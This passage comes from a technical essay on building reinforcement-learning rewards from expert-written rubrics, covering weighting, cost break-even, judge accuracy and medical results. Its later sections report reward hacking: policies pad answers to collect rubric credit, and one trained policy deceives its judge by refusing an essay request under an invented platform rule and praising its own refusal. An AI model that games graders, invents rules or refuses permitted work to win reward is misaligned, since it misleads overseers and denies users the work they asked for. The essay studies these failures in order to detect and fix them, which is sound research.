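Medical advice is different because patients often can't judge it. They can tell whether an answer was clear, kind and relevant, but not whether it missed a rare disease. Waiting for the outcome doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one person in 100 with a certain kind of headache has a dangerous condition. A model that tells everyone with that headache to rest will be right for 99 of them, who will recover and may rate it highly, while the other person may never send a rating. If the model correctly asks everyone about the warning signs and sends some of them to hospital, many of those it sends will wait a long time to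 learn that they're fine, and may rate it lower.

A doctor grading the same answers can give the missed emergency far more weight than the 99 pleasant conversations. For medical advice, the developer should base the reward for accuracy and safety on experts' grades, and could use patients' reactions to reward clarity among answers that already meet the experts' standard. Patients' complaints can also help the developer choose which conversations doctors review. The doctors also need to see a random sample of highly rated answers, because a falsely reassured patient has no reason to complain.

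## Having experts write rubrics for a model to apply

A doctor who grades a policy's medical answers has to apply the same knowledge to every rollout. She could instead write down once what a good answer to a question must contain, and have a language model check each rollout against her list.

### From criteria to a reward

The expert gives each criterion a weight, and an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet in every rollout. A rollout's reward is the combined weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

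For k criteria with weights w₁ to w_k, where the mark c_j is 1 if the rollout meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't,

reward = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

Suppose a lawyer writes three criteria for an indemnity clause. The clause must survive a sale of the client (weight 5), cap the client's liability (weight 3) and set a deadline for claims (weight 2). A draft that meets only the first and third scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

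These three criteria can produce seven different rewards, while a pass-or-fail grade has only two. The extra values are most useful on hard tasks, where there may be no fully correct draft in a group. Pass-or-fail grading then gives every draft zero and the policy learns nothing, but the rubric can still give a higher reward to a draft that at least sets a deadline. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) makes this partial credit a central argument for rubrics.

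Partial credit also lets good points offset a serious fault. In one task from the training data that Gunjal and colleagues released, the model must say how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. An answer that recommended 780 could still meet the criteria for using the formula, using the patient's data and interpreting the test result. It would score about 0.38 with the weights the researchers assigned to each type of criterion. If every other rollout in the group scored lower, GRPO would reinforce this answer.

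A penalty can prevent this. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source software for rubric grading in which criteria can have negative weights. The software subtracts penalties from the points earned, then divides by the sum of the positive weights. If the lawyer adds a penalty of 6 for inventing a legal authority, the draft that earned 0.7 falls to 0.1. The software raises any negative result to zero, so very heavy penalties give all the bad drafts the same score.

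### Separate marks or one overall score

The judge can also read the whole rubric and give the rollout a single score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. With this method, the judge decides how much each criterion matters in each case. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, this method did better overall than adding up separate marks. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle.

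Marking each criterion separately lets a developer see which ones the judge gets wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch call the judge separately for each criterion, so that a good impression on one is less likely to influence the others.

Random mistakes also partly cancel out when there are several marks. Bhattarai and colleagues show that the variance of the error in the reward equals the variance of the error on one criterion divided by

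effective number of criteria = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Weights of 5, 3 and 2 average out random marking errors about as well as 2.6 equally weighted criteria would (100/38). If a judge gets each mark wrong 20 per cent of the time at random, the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 18 equally weighted criteria, it would be about 0.09. Errors that the criteria share don't cancel out, so a judge that is lenient towards confident writing may raise every mark at once.

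Careful weighting may matter less than thorough coverage. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels showing the judge how important each criterion was, the trained policy scored 38.8 per cent on a medical test, compared with 37.2 per cent with the labels. When they kept only the essential criteria, it scored 34.9 per cent. The difference from removing the labels is small enough to be noise, but it gives experts little reason to spend long deciding whether a criterion deserves a 3 or a 4.

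### When a rubric becomes cheaper than direct grading

A direct grade is useful for one rollout, while a rubric works for every rollout of its task. The number of rollouts at which the two cost the same is

break-even point = cost of writing the rubric / (cost of a direct grade − cost of a judge's grade)

The judge costs very little. In a training run by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini 3 Flash graded 8 rollouts for each of 32 prompts at every step, which cost about $12 over 50 steps. That is roughly a tenth of a cent for each of the 12,800 rollouts, even though the rubrics averaged more than seven criteria. In a demonstration of their software, an older Gemini model that reasoned before marking graded 11 answers on five criteria for $0.09, or about 0.8 cents per answer.

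A rubric that takes an expert two hours to write at $125 an hour costs $250. Grading one rollout directly at the lawyers' pace costs $9.85, so the rubric is cheaper if there are at least 26 rollouts to grade.

| Time to write the rubric | Cost | Break-even against a $9.85 grade | Break-even against a half-hour grade at $62.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $62.50 | 6 rollouts | 1 rollout |
| 2 hours | $250 | 25 rollouts | 4 rollouts |
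| 8 hours | $1,000 | 102 rollouts | 16 rollouts |

The two hours are an assumption. For a rubric with 18 criteria, they allow less than seven minutes per criterion, which is tight if the expert has to look anything up. Barber and Denain's interviewees put the market price of a whole training task at $200 to $2,000. Using that price instead, as a rough check, would move the break-even point to between 20 and 203 rollouts.

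The earlier example run has 1,250 tasks and 80 rollouts per task. Two-hour rubrics for all the tasks would cost $312,500, compared with $985,000 for direct grading, and the judge would add $90 to $820. Eight-hour rubrics would cost more than direct grading in the first run but not in the second, because the developer can reuse them. Bhattarai and colleagues make the same point about rubrics written by a model. The developer pays for writing once and for judging at every step, so it makes sense to use an expensive writer and a cheap judge.

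Training still has to wait for the judge model to grade the rollouts, even though people no longer do it. In the experiment by Bhattarai and colleagues, judging took up most of the running time at 2,048 rollouts per step. Long agent transcripts also cost more to judge. A judge that checks 18 criteria separately on a 100,000-token transcript processes 1.8 million tokens for one rollout, although this costs less if the provider stores the repeated text between calls.

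### How accurately a model marks the criteria

The saving is worthwhile only if the model applies the rubric about as well as the expert would. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on students' answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 criteria in total. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the human marks in 78.0 per cent of 819 decisions, and in 80.7 per cent when its prompt included five marked answers.

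Earlier researchers had fine-tuned a much smaller language model on human marks, and its accuracy reached 86.8 per cent. But when they trained it on three of the questions and tested it on the fourth, its accuracy was only 61 to 69 per cent. Fine-tuning a judge on experts' marks therefore looks worthwhile for tasks that recur, but less so for a training set in which every task has a new rubric.

Average accuracy hides large differences between criteria. In another run of the chemistry test, Gemini agreed with the human graders 96.9 per cent of the time on whether a student had said that an electron feels a higher core charge, but only 15.6 per cent of the time on whether a student had partially explained a link between two kinds of energy. It tended to give credit for partial explanations where the graders hadn't. An expert can avoid this by stating exactly what a partial explanation must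 include, or by splitting the criterion in two.

Specialist material is also harder to mark. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) compared several judges' marks with human marks on answers to 500 general prompts and 500 expert-written science and maths prompts. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect marking, the judges averaged 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert ones.

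The wording of a criterion determines how much the judge needs to know. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two criteria for a question about ice. The first is that the answer gives a scientifically accurate explanation of why water expands when it freezes, and the second is that it attributes the expansion to hydrogen bonding. The judge has to know some chemistry to apply the first, but only has to read the answer to apply the second. Similarly, if an expert writes "recommends an appropriate dose", the judge has to know which dose is appropriate.

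Some tasks are too open-ended for a useful rubric. A request to explain machine learning, for example, has so many good answers that a rubric for it will be either vague or arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite open questions as specific scenarios whose answers depend on one or two known points. Telling a model only to make the questions narrower worked badly, because the model wrote questions about documents that didn't exist, and the resulting rubrics mostly tested whether the policy refused to answer.

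Rubrics can also make a small, cheap judge more useful. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes. The policies scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judges used rubrics, and between 0.220 and 0.254 when they didn't. One of the largest gains came with a judge of only 7 billion parameters.

### Training results in medicine

OpenAI's HealthBench test has 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians, or nearly ten per conversation. Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 of the conversations for training and kept 1,000 for testing. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote 16 answers per prompt, and used GPT-4o mini to grade them. When there was a rubric, GPT-4o mini received it with the answer and gave one overall score.

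| Training method | Score on the 1,000 test conversations |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's score with a reference answer in view | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by clinicians | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

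Clinicians' rubrics raised the score by 10.9 points over the plain judge. But showing the judge a reference answer alone raised it by 7.8 points, so most of the improvement seems to come from giving the judge a good answer to work from. Turning that knowledge into criteria added about three points. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method was significantly better than the reference answer, but their results show a difference of 0.3 points.

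The test also favours policies trained with rubrics, because HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of rubric and GPT-4o mini was again the judge. A separate experiment, which used a multiple-choice science test, is less open to that objection. There, a policy trained with rubrics did up to 7 per cent better, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's plain scores.

These comparisons show that a rubric makes a language model a better grader, but not that rubrics are better than human feedback, since a language model gave the scores in both baselines. A doctor who scored the same answers from 1 to 10 would bring knowledge that the plain judge lacked.

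Rubrics may also reward completeness more than an expert would. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had a small model grade doctors' answers to HealthBench questions against rubrics written by doctors. The answers earned only 0.366 of the available points on average. The model may have missed some of what the answers got right, but the rubrics may also require more than a doctor would normally write. A policy that learned to satisfy such rubrics would cover every item, whether or not the patient needed it.

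Rezaei and colleagues got similar results when they trained a small Qwen model on general prompts with rubrics written by people. They tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges its answers against another model's. Its win rate rose from 30.0 to 46.4 per cent, but after correction for answer length, it went from 28.2 to 28.0 per cent. The model had learned to write longer answers, which the judge preferred, and this test showed no sign that it had improved in other ways.

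The $12 run brought only a modest gain. On 81 prompts that Rao and Callison-Burch kept out of training, the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at the best point, then fell to 0.629 as training continued. They used those same prompts to choose the best point. When they generated new answers and used a different judge, the gain was 0.023, which could be due to chance.

### Rubrics against reward models trained on preferences

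A developer who already has experts' choices between outputs could train a reward model on them instead of using rubrics. Chen and colleagues' survey of rubrics cites Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) as evidence that checklists consistently do better than reward models that give a single score, but Zhang and colleagues' results are more mixed.

The starting model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained to follow instructions, and the reward model was Skywork-Reward-V2, which was trained on preferences that people had partly verified. The first two columns below show results on Arena-Hard, which compares models' answers in pairs, and the third shows results on MultiChallenge, a test of longer conversations.

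| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 71.0 | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Reward model | 25.8 | 21.4 | 45.7 |
| Reward model with a penalty for length | 71.4 | 42.3 | 41.8 |
| Rubrics for the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 | 44.5 |
| Rubrics for rewritten questions | 76.5 | 58.9 | 44.5 |

With the original questions, rubrics did better than the length-penalised reward model on creative writing and long conversations but worse on hard prompts. They did not improve on the starting model in either of the first two columns. Clear gains came only when the researchers also rewrote the questions, so a developer who adds rubrics to an existing set of vague prompts may not see them.

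Training on the rewritten questions also raised the policy's score on a test of Chinese legal reasoning from 54.0 to 62.8, although the training contained only general instructions. Training with rubrics for the original questions raised the score from 54.0 to 56.4.

Zhang and colleagues report that training with the reward model was unstable because answers kept getting longer, even with the penalty, until they exceeded the tests' limits. A developer who controlled length better might get better results from the same reward model. The comparison also doesn't show how experts' rubrics would have done, because a language model wrote all the rubrics.

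None of these experiments compares rubrics with direct expert grades. Ye and Benton provide the closest evidence. Their repeatedly updated rubrics recovered up to about a third of the gain from training on a stand-in expert's own scores. Those rubrics had to cover all the stories or all the plans, so rubrics written for single tasks might do better. But the lawyers in JudgmentBench recognised better drafts more reliably by comparing them than by scoring them with task-specific rubrics. If lawyers lose information when they apply a rubric, an LLM judge that applies it perfectly will lose that information too.

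The break-even calculation therefore shows when a rubric costs less, which doesn't necessarily make it the better choice. To estimate the loss in quality from using a rubric, a developer can compare the judge's advantages with an expert's on a sample of groups, as Ye and Benton did with their graders.

### Who should write the rubric

A language model can write a rubric for a few cents, so the rubric would break even at the first rollout. In the HealthBench experiment, rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers did about as well as the clinicians' rubrics, but rubrics written without reference answers did worse. An expert may therefore be able to write a reference answer and let a model write the rubric from it.

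Rezaei and colleagues found a clearer advantage for rubrics written by people. They trained policies on the same prompts with rubrics written either by people or by OpenAI's o3-mini. Human rubrics led to better results on seven of nine measures. On expert science and maths prompts, a policy trained with human rubrics had a win rate of 51.8 per cent, compared with 46.4 per cent for one trained with o3-mini's. On multiple-choice science questions, the two policies were nearly equal, at 36.2 and 36.6 per cent.

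One example from Dhole shows what a model can leave out of a rubric. A woman in labour at a small rural health post with no surgical unit asks what to do if there are complications. The doctors' rubric includes points for telling her to raise her hips if the umbilical cord comes out first, and a penalty for recommending manoeuvres she couldn't perform on herself. The rubric from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model includes criteria for an urgent transfer and a list of warning signs, but the rest is mostly general advice about caution.

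The model's rubric also contains a mistake that would make it useless as a reward. Five of its ten criteria subtract points for things a good answer does, such as avoiding advice to manage complications at home. An answer that met all ten criteria would earn 17 points and lose 17, for a score of zero. Mistakes like this may help explain why the doctors' answers averaged −0.035 on the model's rubrics. An expert would have to read the rubric to find the wrong signs, but could then correct them in under a minute.

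Across 300 HealthBench questions, about 56 per cent of the doctors' criteria had no close match in the model's rubrics, and about the same share of the model's criteria had none in the doctors'. Both figures depend heavily on how close a match has to be. With a looser threshold, only 9 per cent of the model's criteria were unmatched. Some of the model's unmatched criteria may have been reasonable ones that the doctors hadn't thought to include.

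Showing the model the doctors' rubrics for 20 similar questions reduced the share of criteria it missed to 41 per cent. The correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the doctors' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.46 when the model was fine-tuned on the doctors' rubrics instead. The examples also made the model repeat itself more, often by rewarding a behaviour and separately penalising its absence. A correlation of 0.55 still leaves a lot of disagreement, though a larger model would probably need less help.

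Experts could write full rubrics for a sample of tasks, and a model could use them as examples when it drafts the rest. If an expert then spends half an hour correcting each draft, the break-even point is about six rollouts. People tend to accept a model's suggestions, so the expert should note the most important points before reading the draft.

Generic rubrics are a poor way to save money. Dhole found that LLM judges often marked broad criteria, such as accuracy or completeness, as met by both good and bad answers. Gunjal and colleagues got worse results when they used the same general list of criteria for every prompt.

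### Adding criteria during training

An expert who writes a rubric before training has to predict what the policy will get wrong. Rezaei and colleagues give the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, where the rubric awards 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers both say this, but one adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about acid. Both get full marks, so training does not favor the first.

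The paper's method, OnlineRubrics, adds criteria as such differences appear. At each training step, the current policy and an earlier version each answer the prompt eight times. A language model compares the answers in eight pairs and proposes criteria for meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover. It then removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria, and the judge grades the rollouts with the longer rubric.

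Rezaei and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for doing this. Suppose there is a complete list of criteria for a task, and the rubric contains only some of them. The difference between the policy update that the rubric produces and the one that the complete list would produce is then at most

(size of the policy's typical response to a change in its parameters) × (total weight of the missing criteria)

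Each valid criterion added to the rubric lowers this limit. The result doesn't show how to recognise a valid criterion, and there may be no complete list of criteria for a short story.

| Test | Human rubrics | With added criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric score, general prompts | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Rubric score, expert prompts | 39.2 | 41.5 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 46.4 | 55.0 |
| AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length | 28.0 | 30.4 |
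| Multiple-choice science questions | 36.2 | 38.1 |

The added criteria improved every measure here, but only by about two points, except on the uncorrected win rate, which rewards length. Having the model propose criteria from one answer at a time gave a win rate of 48.1 per cent on AlpacaEval, and comparing answers in pairs generally worked better.

A language model proposed all the new criteria. Experts could not work fast enough to do this at every step, but they could do it once or twice in a run. At the lawyers' median pace, eight comparisons take about 15 minutes and cost $32. Eight comparisons for each of 1,250 tasks would cost $40,000, plus pay for the time spent writing the new criteria.

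Rubric criteria can also come from experts' comments on rollouts. A doctor might note that an answer gave the right dose but never said when to test the patient's blood again. If the developer turns that comment into a criterion, it applies to every later rollout of the same task, whereas a comment on one rollout helps only if the developer trains on it in some way. Ye and Benton's rubric updates used graded rollouts in much the same way.

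Changing a rubric also changes what a reward of 0.7 means, so a developer can't compare rewards from before and after the change to tell whether the policy has improved. Rezaei and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring progress on separate prompts whose human-written rubrics stayed the same throughout.

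## How rubric rewards are gamed, and how expert checks detect it

A policy's rubric score can rise when it shouldn't, either because the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet or because the rubric has no criterion for what is wrong with the answer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of a missing criterion in *Rubric Armor*. An answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric covers only the name of the capital, so a judge that applies it correctly gives the answer full marks.

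A better judge can give credit wrongly less often, but it can do little about a criterion missing from the rubric, because it is instructed to apply the rubric as written.

### When the judge credits too much

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two failures separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions and on science questions, each time with two judges. The open model GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate and more expensive than the other judge, GPT-4o mini. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its marks were not used in training.

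Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had started to credit since the previous check and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21% throughout | 19% to 28% throughout |

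By the end of the medical run with the cheap judge, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria the whole panel considered unmet. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same increase.

The training curves looked like those of an over-optimised reward model. GPT-4o mini's scores kept rising until the end of the medical run, but the panel's average peaked at 0.38 around step 250, then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, the policy improved from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent by step 200, then fell to 27.7. The policy trained with the better judge reached 31.9 per cent and stayed near that level. A developer watching only the training reward would have had no reason to stop either run.

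Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36 per cent of cases, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, such as stating a dose when the criterion required both a dose and a date for the next blood test. In 35 per cent, it credited something the answer had only implied. In the remaining 29 per cent, it accepted a related concept or the right general topic in place of the specific claim. The cheap judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the better one, but in nearly the same proportions.

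### Why a test before training can mislead

The researchers also compared the models' marks with experts' marks on 100 medical and 100 science prompts, about 3,200 decisions in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
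| Panel models | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |

On this test, the better training judge was about as accurate as the panel, and the cheap one was only four to six points behind. A developer might reasonably have chosen the cheap one based on these results, but the test used answers from older GPT-4 models, which nobody had trained to score well with either judge. A mistake that is uncommon in ordinary answers can become common once a policy is rewarded for it.

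The direction of a judge's mistakes also matters, because a policy can exploit wrongly given credit by producing more of whatever earned it, while wrongly refused credit mostly deprives it of rewards it deserved. Compared with the panel, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 19.8 per cent of science criteria and wrongly refused credit for 4.4 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 5.5 and 2.4 per cent. A single accuracy figure combines the two kinds of mistake, so a developer who tests a judge against experts should count them separately.

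Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs neither experts nor a stronger judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average per token of [log π(answer | question) − log π(answer | question, rubric)]

A gap near zero means the policy already writes much as it would if it could see the rubric. In all four runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. A developer could therefore use the gap to detect when training with a weak judge has stopped improving the policy. The gap can't reveal a missing criterion, because the comparison answers were written to satisfy the same rubric.

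### When the rubric leaves something out

The better judge did not solve the problem. In the medical run that used it, a panel of three models applying the rubrics preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's on 85.8 per cent of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4 per cent.

| Quality, judged without the rubric | Before training | After training |
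|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The content of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90 per cent of their weight was for things an answer should contain, and under 9 per cent was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can fairly easily list the facts and warnings that belong in a medical answer, but they can't list every way an answer might mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent by weight, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any answer.

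Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims. The proportion of claims that were false was almost unrelated to how many "include this" criteria an answer met, so the extra errors seem to come mainly from making more claims. The extra errors are still a problem for patients, who may act on any false claim.

It is uncertain how much worse the answers really became. The models that judged without a rubric were told to prefer a short, accurate answer to a longer list with several errors, so they were bound to penalise padding. No experts gave overall verdicts on the answers. Experts might also have written more balanced rubrics than the ones used, which came from RubricHub, a collection written by language models. In HealthBench's rubrics, which doctors wrote, 22.5 per cent of the weight is for avoiding something. That is still a minority, so expert authorship may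 reduce the imbalance without removing it.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) give examples of this padding in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained the same Qwen model with a standard rubric reward and asked it whether allergies cause coughing. It gave a reasonable answer and signed off with "Stay well!" It then repeated the same points under the heading "Detailed Information", signed off again and began another section on medication. In a physics problem, the model correctly calculated the work done as 2π, then added a verification step that wrongly called the force field conservative, which would make the work zero. It finished by repeating 2π with an explanation that made no sense.

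### Making the policy pay for padding

A standard rubric reward measures recall, the share of required content that an answer includes. Ryu and colleagues add precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are necessary and correct. They calculate their reward, FORK, in four steps.

1. A language model splits the answer into sentences and finds which ones help to meet each criterion.
2. Each criterion that the answer meets has one point of credit, divided equally among those sentences. If three sentences all advise seeing a doctor, each gets a third of a point.
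3. The judge sets a minimum credit for a sentence to count as necessary, and separately marks whether each sentence is correct.
4. The reward combines precision P with recall R:

reward = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, rubric coverage and precision count equally. Suppose one answer meets 80 per cent of the rubric, but only 30 per cent of its sentences are necessary and correct. Its reward is 0.44. Another answer meets 70 per cent of the rubric, and 60 per cent of its sentences are necessary and correct, so its reward is 0.65. A standard rubric reward would score the first answer higher.

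The table shows results on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 grading. The fourth column compares each trained policy's answers with the untrained policy's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Preferred to untrained policy | Length (untrained = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 1 |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 3.8 |
| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 3.5 |
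| Criteria added during training | 38.7% | 26.8% | 10.6% | 3.6 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 1.5 |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 1.5 |

The two general criteria were that every part of an answer should be necessary and every claim correct. Adding them to the rubric hardly helped, perhaps because they carry little weight beside a long list of things to include. Adding criteria during training, as in Rezaei and colleagues' OnlineRubrics, did not stop the padding either. For a simpler reward, the judge picked the better of two answers overall, considering coverage, necessity and correctness. This did nearly as well as FORK on preference, but the trained policy covered less of the rubric.

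FORK made answers more complete than the untrained policy's but not more accurate. GPT-5.4's average rating for factual correctness was 4.90 before training, 4.81 after training with FORK, and 3.77 after training with the standard reward. So FORK prevented most of the drop in accuracy that the standard reward caused.

The preference figures also depend heavily on how the judge is instructed. One variant of FORK used precision criteria that a language model had written for each question before training. Its answers beat the untrained policy's 20.7 per cent of the time under the main judging instructions and 88.6 per cent under another set. FORK itself scored 68.0 and 84.8 per cent, so the variant did worse than FORK under the main instructions and better under the other set. Both sets of instructions sound reasonable, and further automated grading would not show which produces verdicts closer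 to a doctor's.

### When a stronger model is fooled as well

Researchers often test a judge by training a policy with it and then scoring that policy with a stronger judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail. The researchers, at Meta and Yale, used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to reproduce the gold judge's reasoning first. The researchers then used each judge to train policies.

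Policies trained with judges that answered immediately eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge, while their gold scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. With judges that reasoned, the gold scores rose too, slowly at first and then sharply after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so those judges had succeeded by the usual standard.

The researchers read the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy and found that it had learned to deceive the judge. When asked for at least 350 words on habits for success, the policy refused, claiming that platform rules banned writing text. It then added a line suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up rule prohibiting that exact request. The researchers inspected more than 100 examples, and all of them used the same approach. The gold judge's instructions already warned against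 such tricks, and several further changes to them didn't help.

A person who had asked for the essay would have seen at once that the policy had not written one, but the trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6 per cent on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2.

Rubrics did not prevent reward hacking here. When the gold judge wrote a rubric for each prompt, its agreement with a 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately rose slightly, from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge still earned high scores from it while their scores from the gold judge fell.

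Agreement with the gold judge also predicted training results poorly. Two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges scored 85.9 and 85.1 for agreement, but only the one trained on the gold judge's reasoning led to high scores from the gold judge. It may have learned the gold judge's weaknesses along with its standards. Ye and Benton's best method likewise trained a grader on a stand-in expert's written assessments, and the same stand-in was then used to measure the method's success. Liu and colleagues' findings are a strong reason to have people read the outputs in any experiment of this kind.

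### Which remedies experts have tested

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) look for a rubric's weaknesses before training. One model writes answers that should score well on a criterion while violating its purpose, and a second model checks whether the high-scoring answers really are exploits. One example is a fluent customer-service reply that invents a 60-day return period when the shop allows 30. The researchers then edit the criterion, for instance by adding a maximum score or stating what shouldn't earn credit. They also found that judges can agree closely on scores even when the rubric is easy to exploit.

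*Rubric Armor* uses a similar cycle of attack and repair on the rubric for each question. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. The judge grades all rollouts for a question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their advantages comparable. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for studying how such faults arise, in which researchers give the judge a known bias and observe whether the policy exploits it.

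| Remedy | Result | What judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate judge (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Far fewer wrong credits, but answers still padded | Three stronger models, tested against experts on other answers |
| Precision added to the reward (Ryu and colleagues) | Preferred to the untrained policy 68.0% of the time | GPT-5.4 |
| Judge that reasons first (Liu and colleagues) | High scores, earned by deception | GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 |
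| Editing criteria after simulated attacks (Roy and colleagues) | Successful exploits fell from 46.4% to 36.0% | A separate language model |
| Attacking and repairing each rubric (*Rubric Armor*) | Best trained policy in 13 of 15 comparisons | Standard benchmarks |

Only the first of these has a direct link to experts, and that link is limited because the experts marked individual criteria on answers from other models. They did not judge whether the trained policy's answers were better overall, which is the question on which the panel's verdicts with and without the rubric conflicted. FORK is promising, but a developer who adopts it for medical advice should still have doctors compare a few hundred answers from before and after training.

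*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, compared grades from five language models with existing expert grades on argumentative essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to make a model produce harmful content. The simplest method, putting the whole rubric in a single prompt, reduced the average gap between the automated score and the expert's by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Breaking the criteria into smaller parts consistently did worse, as did having software optimise the prompt. Gunjal and colleagues similarly found that one overall score worked better than adding up separate marks.

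In several cases, the single-rubric method was at least as accurate as non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. That comparison came from a small pilot, and it doesn't show that an automated grader can match another expert. Dev and colleagues recommend replacing or assisting non-expert graders with automated ones, but advise developers to test their own graders against experts in the field first. The pilot also didn't use answers from a policy trained against its graders, so a developer needs to repeat the comparison with experts during training, on the policy's current answers.

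### Checking a run with experts

A check during training can follow four steps.

1. The developer draws a random sample of the current policy's rollouts, with one rollout per task.
2. Experts give each rollout an overall grade without seeing the rubric or the judge's score. They then mark the rubric's criteria on some of the same rollouts.
3. The developer compares the experts' grades with the judge's, and with the experts' grades from the previous check.
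4. If the judge's average has risen while the experts' has fallen by more than chance would explain, the developer stops training, returns to an earlier copy of the policy and repairs the reward.

Taking one rollout per task matters because rollouts for the same task resemble each other. If half the variation in grades comes from differences between tasks, the average of 96 grades from six tasks, with 16 rollouts each, is about as precise as the average of 11 grades from separate tasks. Hiding the judge's scores matters because, as Schroeder and colleagues found, people tend to move towards a suggestion. The order of the questions also matters, because an expert who has just read the rubric may overlook whatever it omits.

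Collecting both an overall grade and marks on the criteria shows which part of the reward needs repair.

| Experts' marks on the criteria | Experts' overall grades | Likely problem and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the judge's, and the gap is growing | Flat or falling | The judge credits too much. Use a better judge or make the criteria more specific. |
| Close to the judge's, and rising | Falling | The rubric leaves something out. Add penalties or reward precision. |
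| Close to the judge's, and rising | Rising | None visible. Continue training. |

The number of grades determines how small a fall the developer can detect. Suppose experts grade out of 100 and their grades have a standard deviation of 15 points. If each of two checks has n grades, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

15 × √(2/n)

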